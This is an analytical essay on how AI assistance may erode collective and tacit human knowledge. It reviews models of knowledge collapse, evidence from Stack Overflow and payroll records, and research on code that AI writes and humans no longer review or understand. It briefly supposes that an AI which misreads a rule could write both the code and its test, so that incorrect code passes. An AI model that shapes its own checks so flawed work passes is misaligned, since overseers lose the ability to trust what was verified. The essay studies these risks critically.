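The number 4 comes from what happens when general knowledge is almost gone. Suppose the remaining knowledge halves. Keeping it at the new level takes only a quarter as much effort, because a small change in the world degrades a rough estimate less than a precise one. If the elasticity is 2, people halve their effort, which is more than enough, and knowledge grows back. If the elasticity is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge and effort both keep falling.

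When effort is this elastic and the AI is only moderately accurate, a community that starts with general knowledge above a tipping point settles at a high level, while one that starts below it eventually falls to zero. More accurate AI lowers the high level and raises the tipping point until the two meet at the collapse threshold. Above that accuracy, every community ends with no general knowledge, however much it started with. A small improvement in the AI that crosses the threshold can therefore take the long-run level from fairly high to zero.

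If the elasticity is below 4, there is no trap, and a community with any general knowledge recovers to a single stable level. But more accurate AI still lowers that level, and pushes it towards zero if accuracy rises without limit. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives professions with mandatory training as an example of this milder case.

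### The best accuracy is not the highest

More accurate advice improves today's decisions but reduces the general knowledge available for later ones. As accuracy rises, the first effect weakens because there is less left to improve, and the second strengthens because general knowledge is most valuable when it is scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, there is a best level of accuracy, beyond which people are worse off in the long run. That level may be zero. In the simplified version, it is 0.5, where people still make the full effort and quality stays at 0.80 permanently.

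This conclusion depends on ignoring the years before quality settles. In the table, quality under perfect advice starts at 1.000 and doesn't fall below 0.80 until the twelfth period. Total quality over the first 24 periods is still slightly higher with perfect advice than with the "best" accuracy. The paper compares policies by their long-run average, which gives no weight to any finite stretch of time. Someone who cares more about the next ten years than the distant future could reasonably choose more accurate AI, even if the model is right.

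For communities in the elastic case, Acemoglu and colleagues propose weakening the AI's advice in two phases by adding random errors to it. A regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge rises above the tipping point. The regulator then allows advice again but caps its accuracy at the best level. The first phase is unnecessary if general knowledge is high enough. It doesn't work if general knowledge has fallen below the tipping point that would apply without any AI, because even a complete ban would leave people with too little reason to learn.

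The cap on accuracy would be hard to set. In very large communities, the best accuracy is a fixed fraction of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that this keeps a planner away from the collapse point, but by their formula the fraction is above 80% in the case with a trap. A regulator who aimed for the best level and overshot it by 25% would cause the collapse the policy was meant to prevent.

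A general cap would also be hard to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that any company that did so alone would lose customers to its competitors. They think rules for a single profession are more realistic, because some professions already restrict how their members may give advice.

The model's other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, for instance through public forums and professional networks. This always helps, because the same effort teaches more people. But the returns diminish severely. Doubling the accuracy that a very large community can withstand requires roughly squaring its capacity to pool knowledge.

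AI could do some of this pooling, though not always well. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no way of training it reliably improves what people end up believing. Separate systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve those beliefs, and replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

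### How much depends on the assumptions

In this model, the collapse occurs only under conditions that nobody has shown to hold. According to Kallel and El Louadi, people on social media nonetheless presented the model as a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge.

The most important of these is the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure. An elasticity above 4 is very high. Economists who study how working hours respond to pay usually find values well below 1, though learning may be different. Kallel and El Louadi add that doctors, lawyers and engineers have reasons to keep learning that AI does not remove, such as licences, reputations and the risk of being sued. They expect elasticity to vary widely between fields, so there may be no single answer for a whole society. Acemoglu and colleagues partly accept this and give medical training as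 a case where effort is probably not very elastic. They would reply that general knowledge still shrinks in such fields, but without a trap.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring the elasticity by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times. Researchers would count what people still contribute in public, such as documentation and explanations, and would distinguish people who contribute less from those who stop. This would measure the response over months or a few years, but a collapse depends on how people behave after habits and institutions have had time to adjust.

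The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge looks even weaker. AlphaFold, an AI system, has produced predictions of protein shapes that any biologist can use. AI can also help people share what they learn. If an assistant turns a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a publishable report, the community gets more general knowledge from the same effort.

Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated both points. In one extension of the model, machines add new general knowledge at a steady rate, as they already can in games and formal proofs, where a computer can check the result. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. In another extension, more accurate AI is also better at pooling what people know. General knowledge still disappears as accuracy rises, unless each extra unit of accuracy multiplies the community's pooling capacity by more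 than about 7 if the elasticity is 4, or about 1.6 if it is 1.

I would not put much weight on the first of these replies.

The extension holds the machines' discoveries fixed while their advice improves, although the same technical progress would probably increase both. It also shows that more machine discovery raises general knowledge, so the net effect could be positive or negative. Even if machines kept general knowledge current, people might still be unable to rebuild it, and the model can't represent that possibility.

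People may also use the time AI saves them to learn something else. Kallel and El Louadi cite workplace studies in which people with AI finished their tasks faster. If they spend the extra time on harder problems and share what they find, general knowledge could even grow. The studies did not measure whether they do. The model can't show this either, because it contains only one kind of effort. Acemoglu and colleagues loosen the link between a person's effort and what the community gets from it, and find that the looser the link, the more elastic effort must be before a trap appears. But people in that version still can't shift effort between problems.

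The model also assumes that everyone is alike, lives for one period and learns only for private gain. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real communities include people whose main work is to preserve and teach what others know. Her example, from evolutionary anthropology, is grandmothers. In every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age, and they spend much of their effort on the survival of younger people. AI does not remove a retired surgeon's reason to teach, because she was not teaching to solve her own cases. Robbins notes that a few such people would keep general knowledge from falling to zero, as steady machine discoveries do in an extension of the model.

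She is right about the mathematics, but a floor above zero may still be very low. General knowledge in the model also declines because the world changes, so the surgeon can't just pass on what she learned thirty years ago, and somebody has to keep finding out what is different now. Teachers of this kind were once beginners, so their number depends on how many beginners there are.

People may also go back to learning for themselves when copied answers stop working. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation of this by Collins and colleagues. The simulation builds on Rogers' paradox, the finding that the ability to copy others need not make a population better off in a changing world, because copying works only while someone else keeps learning first-hand. The paradox remained when an AI system was added to copy from, but disappeared when people whose copied answer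 had failed learned for themselves. People can do this only if they notice the failure, and the Royal Navy took years to notice that its lime juice was failing to prevent scurvy.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Acemoglu's, but in its model the AI gets worse, because developers train new systems on text that older ones wrote. Each person gains by using AI but adds a little to the machine-written text, and everyone can end up worse off than before AI existed. In both models, sensible individual choices can add up to a bad result, though neither shows that this is happening now.

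### What happened on Stack Overflow

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. According to Kallel and El Louadi, a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, relative to similar sites and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. This comparison makes a general loss of interest in such sites an unlikely explanation. The decline has continued since. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

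The model predicts that the public signal shrinks as people get answers privately. A programmer who once posted questions where thousands of others could find the answers now asks a chatbot, and no one else sees the reply.

But programmers may still be working through the same problems, now in private chats or on their companies' internal pages instead, where researchers cannot count their discussions. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the main difficulty in interpreting the figures, and counting posts on a single website cannot resolve it.

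Relocation would be much better for the programmers than loss, because they would be thinking as hard as before, but it would still do some harm to everyone else. In the model, effort adds to general knowledge only if other people can use the result, so a move from a public forum to private chats is like splitting one large community into many small ones. AI companies might make some of the knowledge available again by training new models on those chats. A programmer could then get the answer from a model, but could no longer read the argument between people that had produced it.

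### Learning beside an expert

Forums and textbooks contain only what people can write down. Tacit knowledge, such as a banker's sense that a set of accounts looks wrong, passes mainly from experts to the beginners who work with them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) examines what happens to this knowledge when machines take over beginners' work.

People in his model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each working expert needs several novices for routine tasks, and each novice learns exactly the skill of the expert she works for. Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each working expert needs ten novices. The ten best experts then take all the novices and train the whole next generation. The economy grows because each generation learns only from the best experts of the one before.

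If machines take over half of the routine work, each expert needs only five novices. The top ten experts keep 50 novices, and the other 50 go to the experts ranked eleventh to twentieth, who previously had none. Output rises at once, because twenty experts are producing instead of ten and the machines are better at the routine tasks. All 100 novices still have jobs, so employment figures would not reveal a problem. But half of the novices now learn from weaker experts and will later pass on less to novices of their own, which can slow growth.

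The novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings, and no bank will lend against tacit knowledge because it can't check or repossess it. The novices can offer only cheap labour, which the machines have just made less valuable. The top experts therefore have too little reason to keep offering training positions that would benefit the economy as a whole.

Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it saves experts so much supervision time that each can run several projects at once, the best experts may work with more novices than before. New kinds of work that require beginners would help too. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits displacement better, but calls that evidence preliminary.

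Some evidence suggests that working near experts matters. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large company whose offices closed and later reopened. Young engineers received more feedback when they sat with experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. But Ide's model also assumes that machines cannot pass on tacit knowledge, and the best-known workplace study of AI suggests that they sometimes can. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that, among about 5,000 customer service agents, an AI assistant made novices and low-skilled workers 34% more productive but barely affected the most experienced. The researchers think the assistant had picked up the best agents' habits and spread them to the others. In Ide's terms, all the novices gained some access to the top experts. It is less clear whether they could have kept up those habits without the assistant.

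Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a July essay by a university professor, accepts the customer service result but denies that it is reassuring. It argues that such work mostly consists of finding an answer that already exists. Experts are most valuable in cases that nobody has seen before, and there AI can mislead people who lack the knowledge to catch its mistakes. The essay cites an experiment in which consultants using AI did about 19 percentage points worse on a task beyond the AI's abilities. On this view, today's gains from AI depend on people who developed their judgement before it existed and who will retire over the next 20 years.

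The essay's account of why firms don't prevent this is persuasive. A junior analyst who writes a memo with AI hands in the same memo as one who struggled through it alone, so the firm sees only that the first was faster. A firm that hires fewer juniors saves money now and can hope to recruit experienced people from its rivals later, but if every firm does this, there will be no experienced people to recruit. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer suspects that something similar has already happened in Britain's skilled trades without AI, because employers had less reason to train workers who could easily leave. He offers no data for this.

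The essay is less convincing about the next generation. It states as fact a forecast that the new experts will not arrive on schedule. It also concedes that AI could be an excellent tutor, but dismisses this mainly because the author's own students ask for answers rather than hints. Experiments in schools and universities have found that the results of AI tutoring depend heavily on how the tutor works and how students use it.

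### Young workers in the payroll records

The claim that firms are hiring fewer beginners is easier to check. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups, ranked by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three, leaving a relative gap of about 19%. The gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

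Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. Young people left or lost their jobs less often than before in both sets of occupations. The gap appears where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, but not where they mostly use it to help them do the task themselves. This fits the worry about apprenticeship quite well, because the young people who weren't hired never got the chance to learn on the job.

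Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause of the decline. Exposed occupations grew unusually fast during the pandemic and then fell back, so their path was already different before ChatGPT. By November 2022, however, they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other occupations, and the decline continued for more than three years afterward. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed higher interest rates when the first version of the study appeared. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result.

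The researchers find that employment of young workers has fallen by about 18 percentage points more in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this gap to about 9 points. The larger figure may partly reflect something else that went wrong for young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, so education may be part of how AI affects employment. In that case, the adjustment removes some of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

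Remote work may also explain why companies are hiring fewer beginners. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring is much weaker after accounting for remote work, perhaps because managers are reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll records and still found the link. In their main comparison, accounting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. They also found the link in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead. Premise 3 doesn't depend much on who is right, because fewer beginners are learning from experts in either case. But if remote work is the cause, restricting AI would not bring those beginners back.

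More seriously, the payroll records may not represent the country. They overrepresent large firms and AI-exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 percentage points in the payroll sample, but about 2 points in a large national survey, with a margin of error that included zero. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the United States and Britain, so the direction is probably right, but the size is much less certain.

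If the gap stayed at the full 19%, and the young people who were hired learned as much as their predecessors, the exposed occupations would eventually have roughly a fifth fewer experts from those years than they would otherwise have had. Young people could still enter these occupations, and a profession can shrink by a fifth without losing any of its knowledge. The loss would be greater if those who are hired also learn less, because AI does the work they would have practised on or because they have weaker mentors. There are anecdotal reports that some graduates are now joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Ide argues that researchers should follow young workers from firm to firm and record whom they learn from, which job counts don't show.

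## Code that runs but that nobody can explain

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the most important thing programmers produce is the theory of the program they carry in their heads, which a beginner learns by working beside an expert. He considered the documentation secondary. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world and why it is the way it is, and can work out how to change it when the world changes. Naur believed that nobody could write all of this down, because much of it consists of recognizing that a new problem resembles an old one.

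Suppose a tax office's program calculates the tax on each source of a person's income, rounds each amount down to a whole dollar, and adds them up. Someone who owes $10.60, $20.70 and $5.90 pays $10 + $20 + $5, or $35. Rounding down only the total, $37.20, would give $37. A new programmer can see from the code what it does, but not why. A statute may require the rounding, banks may send in forms with whole-dollar amounts that the totals have to match, or a programmer in 1974 may have run out of room on a punched card. If she changes the program to round only the total, she will break the law in the first case, cause thousands of mismatches in the second, and do no harm in the third.

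The program can run like this for decades. Then the legislature taxes a new kind of income, and somebody has to decide whether to round it separately.

Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can carry out. One team had written a good compiler, and a second team wanted to extend it. The second team had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and the first team's advice. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored features that the documents described at length and relied instead on patches that would have ruined the design. The first team spotted these problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

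Naur said that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He thought it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and recommended that a new team throw away the old code and solve the problem afresh.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few cases Naur knew about. It also concerns only the original theory. A tax office that could write a new program from the current statutes can still rebuild its reasoning, even if its old program is dead in Naur's sense.

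### Programs older than their programmers

Long before AI wrote any code, programs stayed in use after the people who understood them had left. The Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, reported in *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016) that several departments still used systems written in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks also depend on. The Social Security Administration had rehired retired employees to maintain its COBOL systems. A second audit, in 2019, examined ten critical systems that agencies needed to modernise. The oldest had been running for about 51 years.

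The retired employees fit Naur's account, but they may have been valuable simply because they knew COBOL. A shortage of COBOL programmers is easier to fix than a loss of the reasoning behind a program, because an agency can teach new programmers the language, perhaps with an AI system to explain the old code. They still won't learn why the program rounds each amount separately. The old systems kept working, and Social Security went on paying tens of millions of people every month, so agencies could keep postponing the replacement.

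### How much code machines now write

Anthropic says its AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April. OpenAI also reports at least 75%, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). All three companies sell AI coding tools, so they have a reason to publicise high numbers.

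These figures measure the share of code that AI wrote, and they are easy to misread because that share can rise without programmers writing any less. If a programmer keeps writing 10 lines a day and AI adds another 40, the AI's share is 80%. The figures also don't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

The single engineer who supervised the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, could not have read all of the new code during the work. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, so reading it all at one line every two seconds would have taken 27 hours a day. But a port moves an existing program to a new language or system, so the old program already determines almost everything the new one should do. People who knew why the old Bun worked as it did still knew afterwards, even if they no longer knew where to find things in the code.

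Bodkin and colleagues also quote people at the laboratories. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The paper quotes only a few people and argues for more oversight, but those people build the systems and have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

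Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or AI may just make fewer of the small mistakes they used to point out.

### The team that could not make a simple change

Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, has done the most to apply the term "cognitive debt" to software teams. In *Cognitive Debt*, a blog post unrelated to the formal model of the same name, she describes a course in which student teams built software products over a semester. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system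 were supposed to work together.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) separates three problems that such a team may have. Technical debt is badly organised code that is hard to change. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system, whereas Kosmyna uses the term for individuals who write essays with ChatGPT. Intent debt is the lack of any record of what the system is for and why its makers chose its design. The tax program may have tidy code, but it has intent debt because nobody recorded the reason for the rounding, and cognitive debt because nobody remembers it.

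Storey thinks AI may reduce technical debt while increasing the other two. Programmers have to form some idea of how code works to write it by hand, even badly, but they can accept code from an AI system without doing so. She acknowledges that this isn't new, since programmers have always copied solutions they didn't understand, but she thinks the gap in understanding can now grow faster and is harder to notice.

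The student team is one anecdote. Storey doesn't compare it with teams that worked without AI, and student projects were getting stuck in the eighth week long before 2022. The case is also a poor example of a hidden loss, because the team's output looked fine for less than two months before it visibly stopped.

Some programmers replied to Storey's first post that teams lose track of their own systems simply because they lack discipline. They said clear specifications, careful reviews, thorough tests and good documentation should prevent it. Storey (2026), in *cognitive debt revisited*, agrees in principle, but argues that AI makes code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams have to hold back deliberately for their understanding to keep up. Companies' records can show whether they do hold back.

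### What the output figures count

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The measure would be the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer proposes and the company then adds to a program. Their data covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

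The average active developer proposed 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI was probably responsible for only part of this increase. By comparing developers only with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target.

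Reverts, in which a programmer undoes an earlier change, stayed about flat as a share of all pull requests. That fits premise 4, but it would also fit a company where nothing had gone wrong. Counts of pull requests and reverts measure how many changes people proposed and how many they found to be bad and undid, but not whether anyone could explain the code. If a developer had changed how the tax program rounds without knowing why it rounded that way, nobody would have reverted the change until a taxpayer or a lawyer complained.

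Before a change goes into a program, a colleague traditionally reads it, which catches mistakes and teaches a second person how the code works. In the company's code review records, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests by then, so these percentages understate how much reviewing people did. By a rough calculation, people commented on two-thirds more pull requests than before, but nine times as many received no human review. The records also don't show whether someone who approved a change without comment had read it carefully.

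Premise 4 therefore holds for this company's target metric but not for everything it recorded, because anyone who looked at the review logs could see that people were checking a smaller share of the code.

He and colleagues also found that AI helped much less with old code. Developers who adopted it produced about 44% more in code collections created since 2022 and about 12% more in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. Naur might have predicted this, because changing an old program depends on knowing why it is the way it is. But the newer collections also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason.

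Outside companies, too, code often seems to get little review from colleagues. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone but their author. Many such projects are small, and some may have nobody else to review the code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined a much larger group, more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They then estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

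| What they counted | Developers with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (batches of saved changes) | 180% more |
| Projects worked on | 50% more |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 30% more |

The number of new apps rose across four app stores, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise.

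Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to do the later steps, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. This is mildly reassuring, because releases might have risen by far more than 30% if people were letting everything through unread. But releases may have become larger instead of more frequent, and people can hold up a release for reasons unrelated to understanding code, such as waiting for the marketing department. The researchers could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and did not measure what developers understood.

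### Asking programmers about their own code

A few experiments in 2026 measured whether programmers knew how their own programs worked. Shen and Tamkin had tested whether programmers learned an unfamiliar library, but a programmer might learn little about a library in general and still understand her own program.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an AI agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave them at most five lines of generic code at a time, so they had to put the game together themselves. The agent users finished sooner and their games worked better, but they scored much lower on 12 unannounced questions about their own code.

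Half of these questions tested memory, for example by asking which functions the code contained. The rest asked what a piece of code was for, or how the website would behave if someone changed it. The agent users did worse on every type except predicting the effect of a change. This exception matters because such prediction is the closest of the four to rebuilding the reasoning, and Storey's students could not do it.

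The students then had to add features to their game without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started with more complete games. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, the agent users did worse. The agent had given them a better program but left them less able to work on it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out over one short task.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 participants, including students, academics and professional developers, write one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants worked 20% faster on the code they had written alone and found 11% more of the errors. Those who relied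 heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

This gap is fairly small, and a stronger AI system might have produced a larger one. The researchers ran a modest model on their own computers, and it failed one of the three tasks in all ten attempts when given only the description. Participants who had that task probably had to study the code to fix it, and they would have had less reason to do so if the model had got it right.

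*How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, from the newsletter RDEL, describes another experiment. Programmers who had used AI were about as good as those who had not at saying where their code performed a given task. They did significantly worse only on open questions, such as why they had implemented something in a particular way. That kind of knowledge is missing from the tax program, so the result deserves a larger study.

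The evidence is mixed. Oertel and colleagues mention an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in understanding between programmers with and without AI. In another experiment, cited by He and colleagues, developers who inherited code written with AI's help found it no harder to maintain. The second result is consistent with the findings of reduced understanding, because the code may be good even if the person who submitted it understands it less.

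People's sense of ownership changes more sharply than their test scores. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students who had used ChatGPT considered 45% of their submitted code their own, compared with 81% for those who hadn't. Their sense of ownership may be accurate, but a programmer can understand code she doesn't consider her own.

All of these experiments used small programs that people had only just produced. Naur and Storey worry about teams that gradually stop understanding a large system over months or years, which none of the experiments tested. Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to test this at AI companies. Independent auditors would pick a recent piece of work and require the people responsible to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If nobody understood an important part, work on it would stop until somebody could explain it. This is close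 to the test for the flood-wall engineers, but it usefully adds consequences for failing. The audits would also give researchers the measurements they lack.

### Is AI another compiler?

For decades, programmers have depended on code they can't explain. Very few of them ever look at the machine instructions a compiler produces, and this has not made software worse. On an optimistic view, AI will extend this practice, and programmers will describe what they want, check the result with tests, and read the code about as rarely as they now read machine instructions.

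This is probably right for a lot of code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, gives the example of code that fetches data from a database and outputs it in a standard format. A programmer can try it out, make a good guess at how it works and glance over it to be sure. The comparison also fits the Bun port quite well, since translating an existing program is much like compiling it.

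The comparison with a compiler fits less well when a programmer starts from a description in ordinary English. Code has a definite meaning, and a correct compiler preserves it. If the tax program rounds each amount before adding, so do the machine instructions. But "calculate the tax and round down to whole dollars" could mean rounding each amount, for a total of $35, or rounding only the total, for $37. An AI system that picks one has made a decision about tax, and nobody in the office may realise it. More reliable systems won't remove this problem, because even a perfect programmer would have to choose or ask, and asking helps only if somebody in the office knows the answer.

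Programmers keep the code they give to a compiler. When the law changes, they edit that code and recompile it. With AI, they usually keep the code it produces, but may lose the conversation in which they explained what they wanted. This is like keeping the machine instructions and throwing away the program. A team can save its requests, but the same request may produce different code the next time.

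When a compiler makes a mistake, its engineers can usually trace it to a particular rule and fix it for everyone, but nobody can yet do this reliably with a language model.

Tests make up for some of these differences. Suppose the tax office has a test to check that a person who owes $10.60, $20.70 and $5.90 is charged $35. If a programmer changes the rounding, the test fails immediately. But she can't learn from the test whether to round the new kind of income separately. And if an AI system misread the rule and then wrote both the code and the test, the code may charge $37 and still pass. In some fields, engineers can have a computer prove that a program meets a precise specification. They can then ignore the code almost as safely as they ignore machine instructions, but somebody still has to know the reasons for what is in the specification.

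A sentence of explanation would help the tax office more than another test. Storey recommends that teams record what they decided, why, and which alternatives they rejected. If the file included the note "round each source separately, because the statute requires it", the programmer would at least know which law to read before handling the new kind of income. Naur seems too pessimistic about using documents to answer a question this narrow. His second compiler team had plenty of documents, but it needed to understand the design of a whole program.

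Storey warns against letting AI write such explanations for a team that has never worked out the reasons itself, because the team will appear to understand its system when it does not. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a tool that tries to avoid this. AI suggests which decisions, pieces of code and tests belong together, and people check the connections and write the account that links them. Storey demonstrates the tool on its own code, which shows how it works but not whether it helps teams understand their systems better.

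AI has also made Naur's remedy much cheaper. Storey suggests that a team that no longer understands a feature could have an agent rewrite it differently and learn from comparing the two versions. The tax office could probably replace its whole program for far less than it would have cost in 1985. Before switching over, it would still have to find out whether the banks depend on those whole-dollar amounts.

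## Reports and policies that nobody has reasoned through

The tax office can at least run its program and compare the result with the statute, but people can't test most reports this way. If an adviser recommends raising a flood wall, the council can't try out the recommendation to see whether it fails, so it judges the report partly by how carefully she seems to have thought. A report therefore conveys a conclusion, but it has also served as evidence that somebody did the thinking.

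### What a good memo used to show

O'Sullivan worried that essays and reports no longer imply that anybody understood anything. Yao applies this concern to institutions, which have long treated a proof as evidence that its author understands the mathematics, and a policy memo as evidence that its author understands the alternatives. This was reasonable as long as people who lacked that competence usually produced worse documents. Once a language model can write a good document for anybody, an institution that still reads documents this way may maintain its output while losing competence without noticing.

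Suppose a ministry has 100 analysts who each write one memo, and 80 of them understand their subject. Those who understand it write a good memo 90% of the time, and the others do so 20% of the time. The ministry gets 76 good memos, 72 of them (95%) from people who understand. Then all the analysts start using a language model that produces a good memo 95% of the time, whether or not the analyst understands the subject. The ministry now gets 95 good memos, but only 76 of them (80%) come from people who understand. That is the same as the share of all analysts who understand, so a good memo no longer helps the ministry's head tell whether its writer does.

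Suppose that over some years the number of analysts who understand their subject falls from 80 to 50. There are still 95 good memos with the model, but without it the number would have dropped from 76 to 55 and somebody would have asked why.

The example shows how a ministry could stop noticing a loss, but not what causes the loss. Yao argues that people keep their judgement by using it, and that each task they successfully hand over removes a chance to use it. The ministry may then reorganise its work on the assumption that it rarely needs such judgement. He offers no data on whether this happens in institutions, though his explanation fits the experiments in which people learned less when AI did the work for them.

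The example also assumes that the model helps both groups equally. An analyst who knows her subject may ask the model for better things and reject its bad suggestions, in which case a good memo is still some evidence that its author understands the subject. Yao used language models to search the literature and polish his prose, and states that he reviewed everything. Neither the polish nor his use of a model shows whether he did the thinking.

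### One memo from draft to archive

The Thursday Thought's *The Empty Room* describes a hypothetical company where one person has a model write a policy, colleagues have their own models summarise it and comment on it, and the board approves a summary. The essay gives no evidence that this is common. However, a memo that goes through the same stages can lose its reasoning in a different way at each one.

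When the river's 1% level rises in the town with the 4.2-metre flood wall, an adviser asks a language model for a memo, which recommends a 4.5-metre wall. Under "assumptions", the memo adds that keeping the old margin is right only if the margin was never meant to cover uncertainty about the flood level. If the adviser had worked out the height herself, she would have had to decide whether it was, and would probably have phoned the engineer. Instead she reads the sentence, finds it sensible and moves on. The memo is better than she could have written alone, but nobody has established what the old margin was meant to cover.

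Her director has forty memos to deal with that week, so he reads a machine-written summary. It recommends adding 0.3 metres to the wall and gives the cost, but omits the assumption about the margin. A human assistant might have left it out too, but would have read the whole memo and could have answered a question about it.

The director, the finance officer and the mayor then approve the plan. If anyone who reads the full memo has an even chance of spotting the unsettled assumption, three people reading it independently would all miss it one time in eight. If all three read the same summary instead, none of them can spot it, but the file still contains three signatures.

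Finally, a clerk files everything. Ten years later, a new engineer finds a clear account of why the wall is 4.5 metres high and naturally assumes that somebody thought about the margin. If the file had contained no reasons, she would have known she had to work them out.

Nobody lied or did anything unusual for a busy office. 4.5 metres may well be the right height, and one call to the engineer before the vote would have settled the question.

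### Reports with invented sources

Real cases often come to light through their references, because anyone can look up whether a book exists. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

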